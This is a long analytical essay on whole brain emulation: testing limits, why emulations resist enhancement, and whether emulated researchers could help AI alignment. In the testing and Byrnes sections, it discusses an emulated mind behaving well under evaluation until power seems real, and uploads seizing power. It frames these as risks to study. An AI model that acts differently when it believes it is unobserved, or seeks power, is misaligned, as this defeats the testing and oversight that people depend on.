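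Work on flies supports this reasoning. Shiu and colleagues' model correctly predicted most of what happened when experimenters switched on one type of neuron at a time, which rarely happens to a fly in nature. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model built from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained to detect motion. The model accurately predicted how individual neurons respond to moving images, partly because the wiring left far fewer parameters to adjust. But it covers only motion detection and leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators.

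Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking networks remain underdetermined even when they include the best available data on connections. Theoretical work reviewed in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* has shown that networks with identical wiring can have very different activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to tell which activity is right. This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody will soon be able to record every neuron in a human brain, but it is less clear how large the subset would have to be.

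The details missing from a scan, such as a neuron's ion channels, may be important. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that the lobster's stomach circuit tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in its neurons' own channels. If the same is true of human brains, a scan would provide the least information about the properties an emulation most needs to get right. But the circuit has only three kinds of neuron, so it is weak evidence about human brains.

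Copying parts works only while the parts receive familiar inputs and follow the rules that researchers measured. Drugs break this condition by changing how the parts respond. If a model combines the effects of several receptors into one number, it may match the person perfectly until a drug blocks one of those receptors. The same problem arises with the two synapses whose strengths multiply to 6, where changing one of them gives 9x or 12x depending on details that nobody could see before the change.

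An emulation's brain chemistry could change even if its owners never gave it drugs, because illness, hunger, stress, lack of sleep and having a body at all also affect it. An emulation with a crude virtual body might have abnormal hormone levels from the moment it started. Its neurons would then be in unfamiliar conditions all the time, even when the person was just reading a letter.

An emulation can go wrong over long periods even in familiar surroundings, because small errors in its learning rules build up. Synapses that became 0.1% too strong each day would be 3% too strong after a month and 44% after a year (1.001³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44). Real brains have feedback that counteracts some drift. Prinz and colleagues thought that animals may adjust their circuits until the rhythm is right, which would explain how such different settings could all work. An emulation with the same feedback would correct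 some of its errors, but the feedback acts slowly, so its rules are among the hardest to measure.

### What tests can prove

An emulation's makers could put it through thousands of emergencies, restoring a saved state after each one so that it remembers none of them. If it fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% whenever p is more than about 3/n, so a perfect record in 10,000 trials gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.0003.

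| Hour-long trials, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost at $40,000 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | $4 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | $400 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $120 billion |

Even with a limit of 0.0003, the emulation could fail many times if people use it a lot. A thousand copies each working 2,000 hours a year would work 2 million hours in total. If each hour carried the same risk as a trial, there could be up to 600 failures a year, even though the makers had never seen one.

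The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the emulation will meet later. Suppose that 99% of its work resembles the tests and 1% is of a new kind, about which the makers know nothing. The limit on its overall failure rate is then

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103,

which is 34 times higher, and nearly all of the increase comes from the untested 1%. More tests of the familiar kind would hardly reduce it.

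Even 10,000 trials could easily be less varied than they seemed. If every trial began from the same snapshot, the results would describe one person in one mood on one day. Hour-long trials also cannot reveal a fault that takes a year to develop. Year-long trials would cost about $350 million each, or $3.5 trillion for 10,000. The makers could realistically afford only a handful, and even ten year-long trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in four.

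Testing would be most useful when combined with some knowledge of how the emulation works. Someone who knows that a fault can come only from the slow learning rules can test those rules directly, in small pieces of simulated tissue, with a tiny fraction of the effort. Engineers check a calculator this way, without trying every sum. To do the same for a brain, they would first need to know that they had found all its parts and all the ways those parts affect one another.

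### When the copy is perfect

If researchers solved all of these problems, and the emulation always acted as the person might plausibly have acted, its owners would know as much about its behaviour as they knew about the person's. They would still have to work out whether the person would behave well.

Whether an emulation accurately copies the original person is a separate question from whether it will behave well. A copy that was slightly more patient than the original would be inaccurate but might be better to work with. An exact copy of someone who would take a large enough bribe would take it too. Comparing the copy with recordings of the original could reveal the extra patience, but not the willingness to take the bribe if nobody had ever offered the original that much money.

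People learn a great deal about one another, but only from evidence drawn from ordinary human lives. An employer can look at decades of someone's work and talk to colleagues who saw that person tired, frightened or tempted. Nobody has observed a person who had been copied, paused, or returned to an earlier mental state.

To an emulation running at five times human speed, a human colleague who took a minute to answer a question would seem to take five. After 40 calendar years, the emulation would have experienced another 200 years of life. No human has lived that long, so there is no evidence about what would happen to a person's memory, loyalties or sanity. Even a flawless model of human biology would only reproduce whatever does happen, and its owners would have to wait to find out.

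Copying would remove some of the usual protection against one person's faults. Organisations often require several people to approve a dangerous decision, because an argument or a threat that works on one may not work on the others. A thousand copies of one person would begin with the same blind spots and accept the same bribes. They would also have to decide who owned the original's savings and who could live with the original's family, and nobody knows how a person would treat 999 rivals with an equally good claim.

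The closest evidence of how an emulation might behave if it gained power comes from rulers and executives, some of whom behaved much worse than their former colleagues expected. But they needed sleep, grew old, and depended on other people who could refuse to help. An emulation that could staff a whole organisation with its own copies would depend on others much less, so the historical record may make the risk look smaller than it is.

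The owners could put copies in a simulated position of power and watch what they did. This would also test the person who was scanned, in a way no employer can today. But an intelligent copy that suspected it was in a simulation might behave well until the power seemed real, and the owners could not show it what real power was like without giving it some. Restoring a saved state would erase the copy's memory of earlier tests, but the copy could still guess that it was being tested.

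## Why an emulated mind would be hard to make more intelligent

An exact copy of a person would be only as intelligent as that person, so making an emulation more accurate would not make it smarter than the original. Chalmers raised this problem when he asked whether human-level AI would soon lead to AI+, his name for AI more intelligent than any human. He argued that it would if people built the first human-level AI by an extendible method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

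A method of creating intelligence is extendible if improving the method can produce greater intelligence. People create human-level minds by having children, but Chalmers pointed out that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Emulation has a similar limit, because a sharper scan or a finer model of the neuron only brings the copy closer to the original. In his paper, Chalmers wrote that emulation is "not obviously extendible". The New Atlantis reported a firmer view from his 2009 talk, that emulation is not extendible.

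Chalmers thought emulation could still speed up the search for a method that can be extended to produce greater intelligence. Emulated researchers might work faster or in large groups, engineers might learn to modify them, and researchers might learn how human thinking works by experimenting on them. But the extra intelligence would come from something other than emulation. Possible changes to an emulation range from buying faster computers to run it, which requires no knowledge of the brain, to redesigning the mind, which requires a great deal.

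### Speed, copies and selection

Running an emulation faster speeds up every part of it equally, so it should think the same way as before. A detailed emulation could reach about five times human speed, and would then do a year's work in about ten weeks. But Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and running an emulation faster would not help it understand a proof that it could never understand at human speed. The outside world would also seem slower to it, which might interfere with learning, since brains learn partly by linking events that happen close together in time. The owners could slow the emulation down for conversations, but it would lose the extra speed during them.

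Making more copies doesn't require any understanding of the brain either. If a fraction q of a project has to happen in sequence, N copies can finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (q + (1 − q)/N).

If a fifth of a task can't be divided among copies, a thousand copies finish it about five times as fast as one, and a million copies are hardly any faster. A thousand copies would also need 20 million H100 chips, about half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. They would all have the same knowledge and overlook the same things. A team of emulated specialists would be more capable, but living specialists could form the same team for far less money.

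Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that an emulation's owners could save its state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. They would then start every short task from a copy of that snapshot and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman expected this to multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. That is plausible, because an emulation that worked eight hours a day would use two thirds of its computing time for sleep and leisure. But he described the gain as one-time, and it would increase the emulation's output without making it more intelligent than it already was at its best.

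Shulman hoped for larger gains from training. The owners could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and copy the best one to start the next generation. The gain from each round depends on how much the copies vary. If their abilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 100 copies will be about 2.5σ above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ, and the best of a million about 4.9σ. Copies of one person would probably differ much less than people do. If a month of different lessons produced a σ of 2 IQ points, the best of 1,000 copies would be about 6 points above the average, and part of that lead would come from luck in the tests.

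More generations could add gains, but lessons mostly improve knowledge and skill, which people can also get from ordinary education. Unlike a breeder, who can combine the traits of two animals, the owners would have no proven way to combine what the two best copies had learned.

Choosing the right person to scan would probably matter more than any of this. An emulation of a great mathematician would be far better at mathematics than one of an average person, and its makers would not have to understand why. But choosing well would only get them to the top of the human range, and AI+ has to be more intelligent than that.

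### Why easy improvements should be rare

To get past the human range, the makers would have to change the brain itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) gave a general reason to expect this to be difficult. In *Algernon's Law*, he proposed that any simple change that makes people much more intelligent must also have an evolutionary disadvantage. Otherwise, a mutation would probably have produced the change long ago, and it would have spread. The name comes from the story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time.

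Yudkowsky later extended the argument to a series of changes. Each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and depends on them behaving normally. One change might do no harm, but each additional change moves the brain further from the conditions in which its parts evolved. Suppose any two changes have a 2% chance of clashing badly. Ten changes form 45 pairs, so the chance that none of them clash is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40%. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, and the chance falls to about 2%.

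Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the evolutionary argument into a practical test. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved to have it. They accept three kinds of explanation:

- **Changed trade-offs:** The trait used to cost too much, but conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce.
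- **Value discordance:** Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and people may want something else. They might welcome a change that improved their reasoning and reduced their interest in having children.
- **Evolutionary restrictions:** The trait would have been useful, but evolution had no way to produce it, and engineers have tools that do.

The evolutionary argument is weaker for emulations than for living people, because emulations fit all three exceptions better. An emulation needs no food, the birth canal doesn't limit the size of its brain, and its makers can alter a single synapse and undo the change a minute later. But even if researchers know why a change didn't evolve, they still don't know what else it would disturb, so the problem of clashing changes remains.

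### Changing the brain's chemistry

The simplest way to change the brain itself is to adjust numbers that the model already contains, such as how strongly one type of receptor responds to dopamine. Shulman suggested altering the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. Engineers would have some advantages over doctors, because they could apply a simulated drug to only one brain region, without harming the liver or heart, and switch it off instantly. But the model would respond as a brain does only if it included the relevant receptors accurately.

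*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares two ways of improving human mental performance. Raising people's blood sugar helps them with demanding tasks, and there is a good evolutionary explanation for why the body doesn't do this all the time, since food used to be scarce. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, but Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about them because sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what. Raising blood sugar is the safer method, but its equivalent might do nothing for an emulation, because the neurons in most models never run short of energy.

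Many other chemical changes make thinking worse. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of memories. Lack of sleep disrupts learning. One of the main theories of psychosis is that it results from too much dopamine in certain parts of the brain. Genes can have subtle effects too. One common variant changes a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and appears to influence how people think.

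These examples show that small chemical changes can alter a mind, but they don't show that the normal settings are the best possible. The brain tolerates many changes. People with different genes and brain chemistry can all think well, and patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still reason and speak. But very few changes are known to improve the brain, and no drug makes a healthy person much more intelligent.

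Genetic variants that raise intelligence would be difficult to copy into an emulation, because many genes act while the brain is growing. An emulation starts with an adult brain, so adding such a gene would come too late to affect its growth.

### Adding neurons and redesigning the brain

Adding neurons is more promising by Bostrom and Sandberg's test. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. Food shortages and the width of the birth canal limited how large the brain could become, but neither limits an emulation.

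Brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.4 among people. A brain one standard deviation larger than average therefore goes with an IQ about 6 points higher (0.4 × 15), and differences in size account for about 16% of the variation in ability (0.4²). Even if the extra size causes all 6 points, the gain is modest. Those larger brains also formed their connections over many years of growth.

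Computers could run a larger brain. If an emulation had 50% more neurons and each made the usual number of connections, it would need about 30,000 chips instead of 20,000 and cost $60,000 an hour. If each neuron instead connected to the same fraction of the others as in a normal brain, the emulation would have 1.5² = 2.25 times as many synapses and cost $90,000 an hour.

The hard part would be connecting the new neurons to the existing ones. Unconnected neurons would do nothing, and randomly connected ones would add noise to circuits that already work. The emulation's learning rules might gradually put the new cells to use, as a child's brain does, but nobody knows whether this would work in an adult brain or how many years of practice it would take.

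The makers of an emulation would also have to decide which brain regions to enlarge. Hanson has suggested enlarging every region in the same proportion, then searching for better relative sizes. Yudkowsky warned against enlarging only the frontal cortex, though it grew a great deal during human evolution. He took an example from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon: Williams syndrome, in which a small piece of chromosome 7 is missing. In people with the syndrome, the back of the cortex is unusually small, while the frontal lobes are closer to normal size. They tend to be very sociable and talkative but have trouble with shapes and arithmetic. Deacon attributed this pattern partly to frontal signals dominating the rest of the brain. This is weak evidence about larger brains, because the missing genes could have other effects, and people with the syndrome may speak well because they practise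 speaking more than anything else.

Engineers might also connect the brain to an ordinary computer program, such as a calculator. They would have to detect when the person intended to multiply, read the two numbers from the activity of neurons, and return the answer in a form that other neurons could use. This would require a good understanding of how the brain represents numbers. The person could get most of the benefit by typing the numbers into a calculator.

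The largest gains might come from redesigning how the brain learns or how its regions work together. To do this, engineers would have to know both what the brain's learning rules are and what they achieve. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) was optimistic about many small improvements but expected large reorganisations of the mind to be very hard, even for a rich society full of emulations. Engineers who knew enough to redesign the brain could also build a new learning system from scratch, and would need the emulation only if they wanted the result to remain a particular person.

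### What trial and error would cost

People who don't know which changes would help could try many and keep the ones that worked. At five times human speed, an emulation would get through a subjective month of about 730 hours in 146 hours. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost about $5.8 million, and a subjective year would cost $70 million. Training a thousand copies for a subjective month, as Shulman suggested, would cost $5.8 billion.

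Changes that take effect quickly would be cheaper to test, since a subjective hour would cost only $8,000. But people's performance varies from one attempt to the next, so a single test proves little. If an improvement is d times the standard deviation of that variation, researchers need about

n = 16/d²

tests with the change and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a small improvement, with d = 0.2, that means 400 tests of each kind. The unaltered emulation needs to take its 400 tests only once, and researchers can compare every change with the same results.

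| Stage | Trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look for quick effects from 1,000 changes | 400 one-hour tests of each change | $3.2 billion |
| Watch the 50 most promising for a month | One copy for each change | $290 million |
| Watch the best 5 for a year | Ten copies for each change | $3.5 billion |

This programme would cost about $7 billion, and the first stage alone would take nine years on one emulation's computer. It might find a few small improvements, but it would also find some false ones. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 25 of 1,000 useless changes would appear to help by chance, so up to half of the 50 changes that reached the second stage could be worthless.

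Testing combinations of changes would cost far more than testing each change alone. Twenty changes that worked separately would have over a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and testing each combination for a month would cost about $6 trillion. Engineers could add one change at a time instead, but the order might matter, and a combination could fail even though each change had worked alone.

Some harm would also appear only after the trials ended. Yudkowsky warned that certain kinds of madness might take a long time to show, and that a person's goals might drift too slowly for them to notice. Shulman proposed having earlier versions of the emulation check the later ones. This would help catch changes the altered copy could not see in itself, but the earlier version would have to recognise a fault in a mind cleverer than its own.

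The trials could also be cruel. Shulman expected most drug-like changes to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and the owners would then delete it and use the computer for another attempt. People disagree about whether an emulation could suffer, but nobody can rule it out. The programme in the table would include about 100 years of experience, much of it in damaged minds.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky complained that anyone predicting such experiments should at least mention that they involved torture and murder. Hanson replied that he saw nothing obviously unethical about experimenting on a willing emulation, or on oneself. Shulman thought that some people would accept deletion if a copy survived. He cited a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third thought or leaned towards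 thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

Consent makes the experiments easier to defend, but the person gives it before the change, and the altered copy might desperately want to stop or to go on living. Even if the person believes that deletion isn't death, that doesn't excuse a month of terror beforehand.

### Emulations that improve emulations

Hanson's case for progress without new theory was mainly about cost. He imagined a project that had built a working but very expensive emulation. Its engineers would try many ways to simplify the software, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, mostly through small improvements, before further savings became hard to find.

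Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding how the emulation worked. He added that any technology able to make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than necessary.

Hanson had the better argument on this point, because removing unnecessary detail only requires engineers to check that behaviour stays the same, whereas increasing intelligence requires them to find something new. But the estimate of $40,000 an hour already includes some of the savings he expected, such as skipping inactive synapses and storing numbers less precisely. If engineers found another thousandfold saving, an emulation would cost $40 an hour, less than a senior professional costs, and the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run two million emulations.

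Replying to Hanson, Shulman argued that emulated researchers could then speed up research on emulation itself. Let s be the knowledge gained so far, measured in years of research, h the amount of hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h·e(s).

What happens next depends on how quickly new knowledge makes emulations cheaper:

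- If e is proportional to √s, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and more hardware shortens them.
- If e is proportional to s², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth explodes until something stops it.

Shulman expected an explosion if the project had enough hardware, while Hanson expected the easy gains to run out. Nobody has measured e(s), because nobody has built a human emulation. Shulman also imagined emulations running thousands or millions of times faster than people, but current chips could not run a detailed model nearly that fast.

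Even an explosion in this equation would add researchers without necessarily making them more intelligent. Shulman thought they would eventually find ways to improve their own minds. He also asked Hanson whether a million copies of a mathematician like John von Neumann, working at a thousand times human speed, could really fail to write a superhuman AI from scratch. Emulation could lead to AI+ this way, but the AI+ itself would come from another method, as Chalmers had said.

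Some opponents of emulation research argued in 2026 that a true emulation of a person could quickly raise its own intelligence by modifying itself. An emulated person would have some advantages, such as being able to test a change on a copy, reverse it and try again, and might be highly motivated to succeed. But they would begin with no more insight into their own brain than any scientist has. They could read every synapse but would not know which ones to change. At five times human speed, they could complete ten years of neuroscience study in two years, at a cost of $700 million, but would still face the same unsolved problems as living neuroscientists.

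Rapid self-improvement therefore seems unlikely for a single emulated person on expensive hardware. It is more plausible for thousands of emulated neuroscientists working for subjective decades on cheap hardware. If they competed, those willing to take the biggest risks with their own minds might be the first to gain an advantage.

### Why trained models are easier to improve

Chalmers expected AI made by machine learning to be extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Events since 2010 have supported him. Companies have made language models much more capable by building larger networks, training them on more data and problems, and improving the training methods. They did this without understanding most of what went on inside the models.

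Engineers can make an AI model more capable without understanding how it works because they control its training. They change the training, and it produces new connections. The makers of an emulation have only the finished brain, with no training process to change.

Engineers can also test an idea on a small model, for a small fraction of the cost, before they use it on a large one, but there is no small version of a person. Tests on an emulated mouse could show whether a change to synapses was safe for mice, but not whether it would make a mathematician better at mathematics.

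Training is also far more efficient than trying one change after another. Gradient descent calculates how a slight adjustment to each connection would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the connections at once. Researchers might be able to train an emulation in a similar way, by giving it problems and adjusting its synapses after each answer. They have already trained the synapses of a single simulated rat neuron to classify images. But training a whole brain this way could overwrite the person's memories and character, and it would amount to machine learning with a human brain as the starting point.

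Trained models are also hard to improve in some respects. Training that improves one ability can damage another or change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Today's models are nothing like the AI that Yudkowsky once contrasted with the brain, a cleanly designed system that could upgrade itself a billion times and prove each upgrade correct. But when training causes such problems, engineers can adjust it and produce a different model, whereas the makers of an emulation can only restore the same person and try another change.

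## What emulation could and could not do for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, even when the systems become too capable for people to check their work. Emulation might make this easier, because a faithful copy of a decent person would start with that person's values, and nobody would have to write them down or train them into a machine. People have proposed using emulations to speed up safety research, to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) by enhancing an emulated person, and to study how human values work.

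In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder takes seriously two advantages that an emulation could have over other AI. It is a specific person with that person's expertise, and it has human values from the start. The other two advantages djbinder considers could be achieved more easily or cheaply without emulation. An emulation's abilities would have known limits, but engineers could design limits into an AI more easily. People might trust an emulation for political reasons, but they could also rely on living people with AI tools, at far lower cost.

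### Running trusted people as researchers

Dalrymple presented his uploading plan at the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a two-day meeting in Oxford. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explains that the plan is appealing because it would run alignment researchers faster, whereas people who worry about AI usually hope to slow it down or make those researchers more productive. OpenAI had a similar plan to build an automated alignment researcher, but its organiser thought an upload might be easier to trust than a language model, because the upload would have started out as a human.

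The idea is older than Dalrymple's plan. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. Salamon suggested that, because people already know a lot about human psychology, they could choose whom to scan and design institutions with the right incentives before the first emulation ran. Many fast copies could then monitor later AI systems that were less like humans. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, described emulation as an unstable intermediate stage that might help people build safe AI.

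Eth (2017) argued in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that even a flawed emulation would be less dangerous than a flawed AI. Brains tolerate small errors, psychiatrists know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and the world already contains billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken it over. Eth also expected emulated people to give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour than living people could, citing Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times as fast as humans. On current chips, a detailed emulation could reach only about five times human speed, which would remove most of that advantage. A hundred years of research by one emulated person would take 20 calendar years and cost about $7 billion. A team of 100 would cost $700 billion and need two million H100 chips.

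Djbinder also doubts that the copy would be fit to work. Small chemical changes can alter a mind, so a slightly inaccurate model of learning might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Djbinder's second objection is that engineers can see much more inside a language model than inside a person, and will have spent far more effort designing and testing it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an emulation's owners could read its internal state as completely as a language model's, though they would have fewer methods for interpreting it. They would also know how the original person had behaved over decades, but that is a poor guide to how someone would act after being copied and sped up.

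Frozen emulations would also struggle with long research projects. Dalrymple thought such copies might still be enough if people can split a hard problem into pieces small enough for someone to solve in one sitting, an approach called "factored cognition". In 2026, people discussing *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* tried to estimate how long each sitting would have to be. One commenter gave a better than 20% chance that a large hierarchy of emulations, each lasting six months, could save the world within five years.

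The essay doubts that copies lasting 30 seconds could do it, because they would be unable to tell good work from bad, and the system would either accept a lot of bad work or reject almost everything. It suggests that five to ten hours might be enough and that a month probably would be. This is a problem for frozen emulations, which djbinder expects to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

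More time might not solve the problem either. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan guessed that ordinary alignment researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a plausible but wrong solution, and that everyone would die when somebody used it. Another questioned the assumption that people would build AGI after the hundred years whether or not they were ready. A third pointed out that people already have a completely effective safety strategy, which is not to build AGI, and they aren't following it. AI companies might also ignore a good plan from the uploads.

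Dalrymple wrote that, in his view, even uploads with working plasticity would not save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

### Enhancing a person into a superintelligence

A more ambitious plan would make an emulated person superintelligent in small steps, in the hope that they would keep their values. Eth thought that emulated people would try to avoid becoming someone they didn't want to be, and that if they came from many cultures, they might come to represent what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

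Changes that raise intelligence would be hard to find, and each one would also have to leave the person's values intact. If each of 20 changes had a 3% chance of damaging those values without anyone noticing, the chance of making all 20 without such damage would be only 54% (0.97²⁰). Some people have suggested stopping after a modest enhancement and having the enhanced people design a safe AI from scratch, but everyone else with the technology would have to stop too.

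Competition from other AI is a bigger obstacle. If AGI came first, as most forecasts suggest, companies would already have AI that was more capable than an emulation and easier to improve. Djbinder argues that the plan could work only if everyone agreed to stop improving that AI and wait, which would probably require a worldwide moratorium.

Eth summarises a related objection from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI designed from scratch would eventually be more powerful than any enhanced brain, so people would have to survive its arrival anyway. If emulations came first, people would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the second transition would be safer with brilliant, ethical emulated people in charge. But Eth also accepts that in an economy like the one Hanson describes, employers would choose emulations for profitability rather than ethics,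 and competition might lead companies to cut corners on safety.

Even if the person's values survived enhancement, they would still be only one person's values. A commenter on the 2026 essay warned that enhanced emulations would have far more power than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated the weak well. Human values include ambition and loyalty to one's own group, and most people have never been able to act on them with superhuman abilities.

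### Studying an emulation as an example of human values

Researchers could instead study the emulation, without enhancing it, to learn what an aligned AI should want. This would require fewer copies, and nobody would need to trust the emulation with any power.

Djbinder doubts that researchers would learn much about human values from an emulation that they could not learn more easily in other ways. Language models trained on huge amounts of human writing already contain a detailed model of what people value, and researchers can interview living people without killing them. Values also differ between people, so one emulation might not be representative, and scanning more people would mean more deaths. Some philosophers care most about what people would want after reflecting for a very long time, but djbinder thinks this reflection is the hardest thing to emulate, because errors in the learning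 rules would build up and nobody could check the result.

Researchers could use saved states to ask an emulated person about the same moral dilemma repeatedly, silencing different groups of neurons or changing the order of the questions, without the person remembering earlier attempts. This would be good evidence about how a brain produces moral judgements, but it would not give engineers a list of values to put into an AI. The emulation would have human values in the same way that a person does, and nobody can read those values from a person's synapses.

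Learning more about what people value also probably wouldn't solve AI developers' main problem. A language model can describe human values well and still act against them, so even with a better description, developers would still need a way to make an AI follow it.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes wishes he could believe that people could copy a brain without understanding it. He imagines an emulation of a very intelligent and kind adult that works perfectly but can't be interpreted, and that random changes usually break. Its owners could run many fast copies and give them time to work out how to build an aligned AGI, and nobody could turn the emulation into anything else. Being hard to understand and modify would make the emulation safer, although it also makes emulation a disappointing route to greater intelligence.

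But Byrnes doesn't think anyone can make such a copy without reverse engineering the brain first. Researchers who had done that could use the emulation in the same careful way, but they would also know how to make different minds. Someone could train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or one whose only innate drive is to raise a company's share price.

| | Copy that nobody understands | Copy made by reverse engineering |
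|---|---|---|
| Could people build it? | Byrnes thinks not | Perhaps, if they had a connectome and enough time |
| Could they check its motives? | Only by testing it and talking to it | Partly, by examining the circuits behind its drives |
| Could they alter it? | Only by trial and error | Yes, deliberately |
| What would other people gain from a leak? | More copies of the same person | The knowledge to build different minds |

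Byrnes argues that whether the dangerous experiments could be avoided depends on who makes the uploads. A secret project with good internal controls might avoid them, but large projects rarely keep secrets for long, and if the makers published their findings, anyone could experiment. Byrnes guesses that other brain-like AGI would follow the first uploads within a couple of years, unless something strange happened, such as the uploads seizing power.

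One commenter suggested solving this by having an AI reverse engineer the brain and scramble the resulting emulation so that nobody could understand it, then deleting the AI. The makers would have to trust the AI to do this honestly and keep no record of what it had learned. If they had an AI that trustworthy and capable, they would have much less need for the emulation.

An emulation that nobody understands would also be less safe than Byrnes's description implies. Brains tolerate many changes, so an emulation might too, even if few of them made it smarter. Its owners could alter its mood, lie to it about the outside world, or threaten it until it did what they wanted. If it gradually became less kind, the people relying on it could tell only from its behaviour.

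The dilemma is strongest if researchers have to reverse engineer the brain before they can emulate it. If they could instead measure how each type of neuron behaves, without learning what the circuits are for, they might end up with a working emulation and only a limited understanding of it. They would still have published many methods that other people could use.

### The danger of partial brain emulations

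Researchers will probably learn to emulate parts of the brain many years before they can emulate a whole person. A partial emulation reproduces some of a brain's abilities or components, such as a piece of cortex or the way a neuron learns. Other people might use it to build a powerful AI without human values.

The worry goes back at least to a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a report on the workshop, were concerned about neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying any particular brain. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* and, as Eth explains, considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the main routes to AGI. It would be messier than a system people designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align, and it would lack the compassion that comes with a complete copy of a decent person.

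Eth drew this as a J-shaped curve, in which an AI's expected safety first falls as its design becomes more like a brain, because the design gets messier, and then rises steeply near a complete copy. Bostrom and Eth both thought people should therefore consider what else a technology would make possible. Bostrom suggested it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if emulation would be safer, because promoting emulation could produce neuromorphic AI by accident. Eth wanted to support tools that would help emulation more than they would help neuromorphic AI, and thought the best candidate was tiny probes that record from inside living brains.

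*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* is a much longer version of the argument. Its author thinks a true emulation of a person would be very good for humanity, because that person could make themselves more intelligent and then prevent a disaster. But solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful, for the following reasons:

1. To be as capable as a person, an emulation needs the brain's powerful algorithms, including the ones that let people learn and form new concepts.
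2. Brain regions, cell types and timescales differ greatly in how hard they are to study, so researchers will master some of them many years before others.
3. Anyone could take the parts that worked and use machine learning to fill in the rest.
4. Training can easily reward usefulness, but it is much harder to reward being human in the right way, so the result would be more capable without being more humane.

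The third step could also happen inside an emulation project. Researchers will lack data about many of the brain's slower processes and may train a network to replace them. The author imagines a copy that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually drifts from human behavior because its learning rules are not human ones. In the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a similar worry about training a large AI model to predict brain activity. She thought the model would be powerful without necessarily being aligned, since it might match the brain's inputs and outputs while doing something different inside.

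A project could try to avoid the danger by copying a whole brain at once and publishing nothing until it succeeded. The author considers this very unlikely to work. The project would take many years and many people, some of whom would leave and take their knowledge with them. A team that knew how to copy a whole brain would also already have known how to copy a small piece of cortex.

The argument depends on how likely a project is to succeed completely. Let p be the chance of complete success, B the benefit if it succeeds, and C the harm from the partial results, which come first whether or not it succeeds. The project is worthwhile only if pB > C. With a 5% chance of success, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the harm. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely to kill everyone might believe the benefit would be that large, but only if the emulation arrived in time to prevent that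 outcome.

### Would AI companies gain anything?

Some commenters thought AI companies had little use for partial emulations. The companies are already improving their models quickly without brain research. Researchers can also read every activation in those models, but this has not given them a theory of intelligence, so a map of neurons might not either. Djbinder estimated that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, which supports this view.

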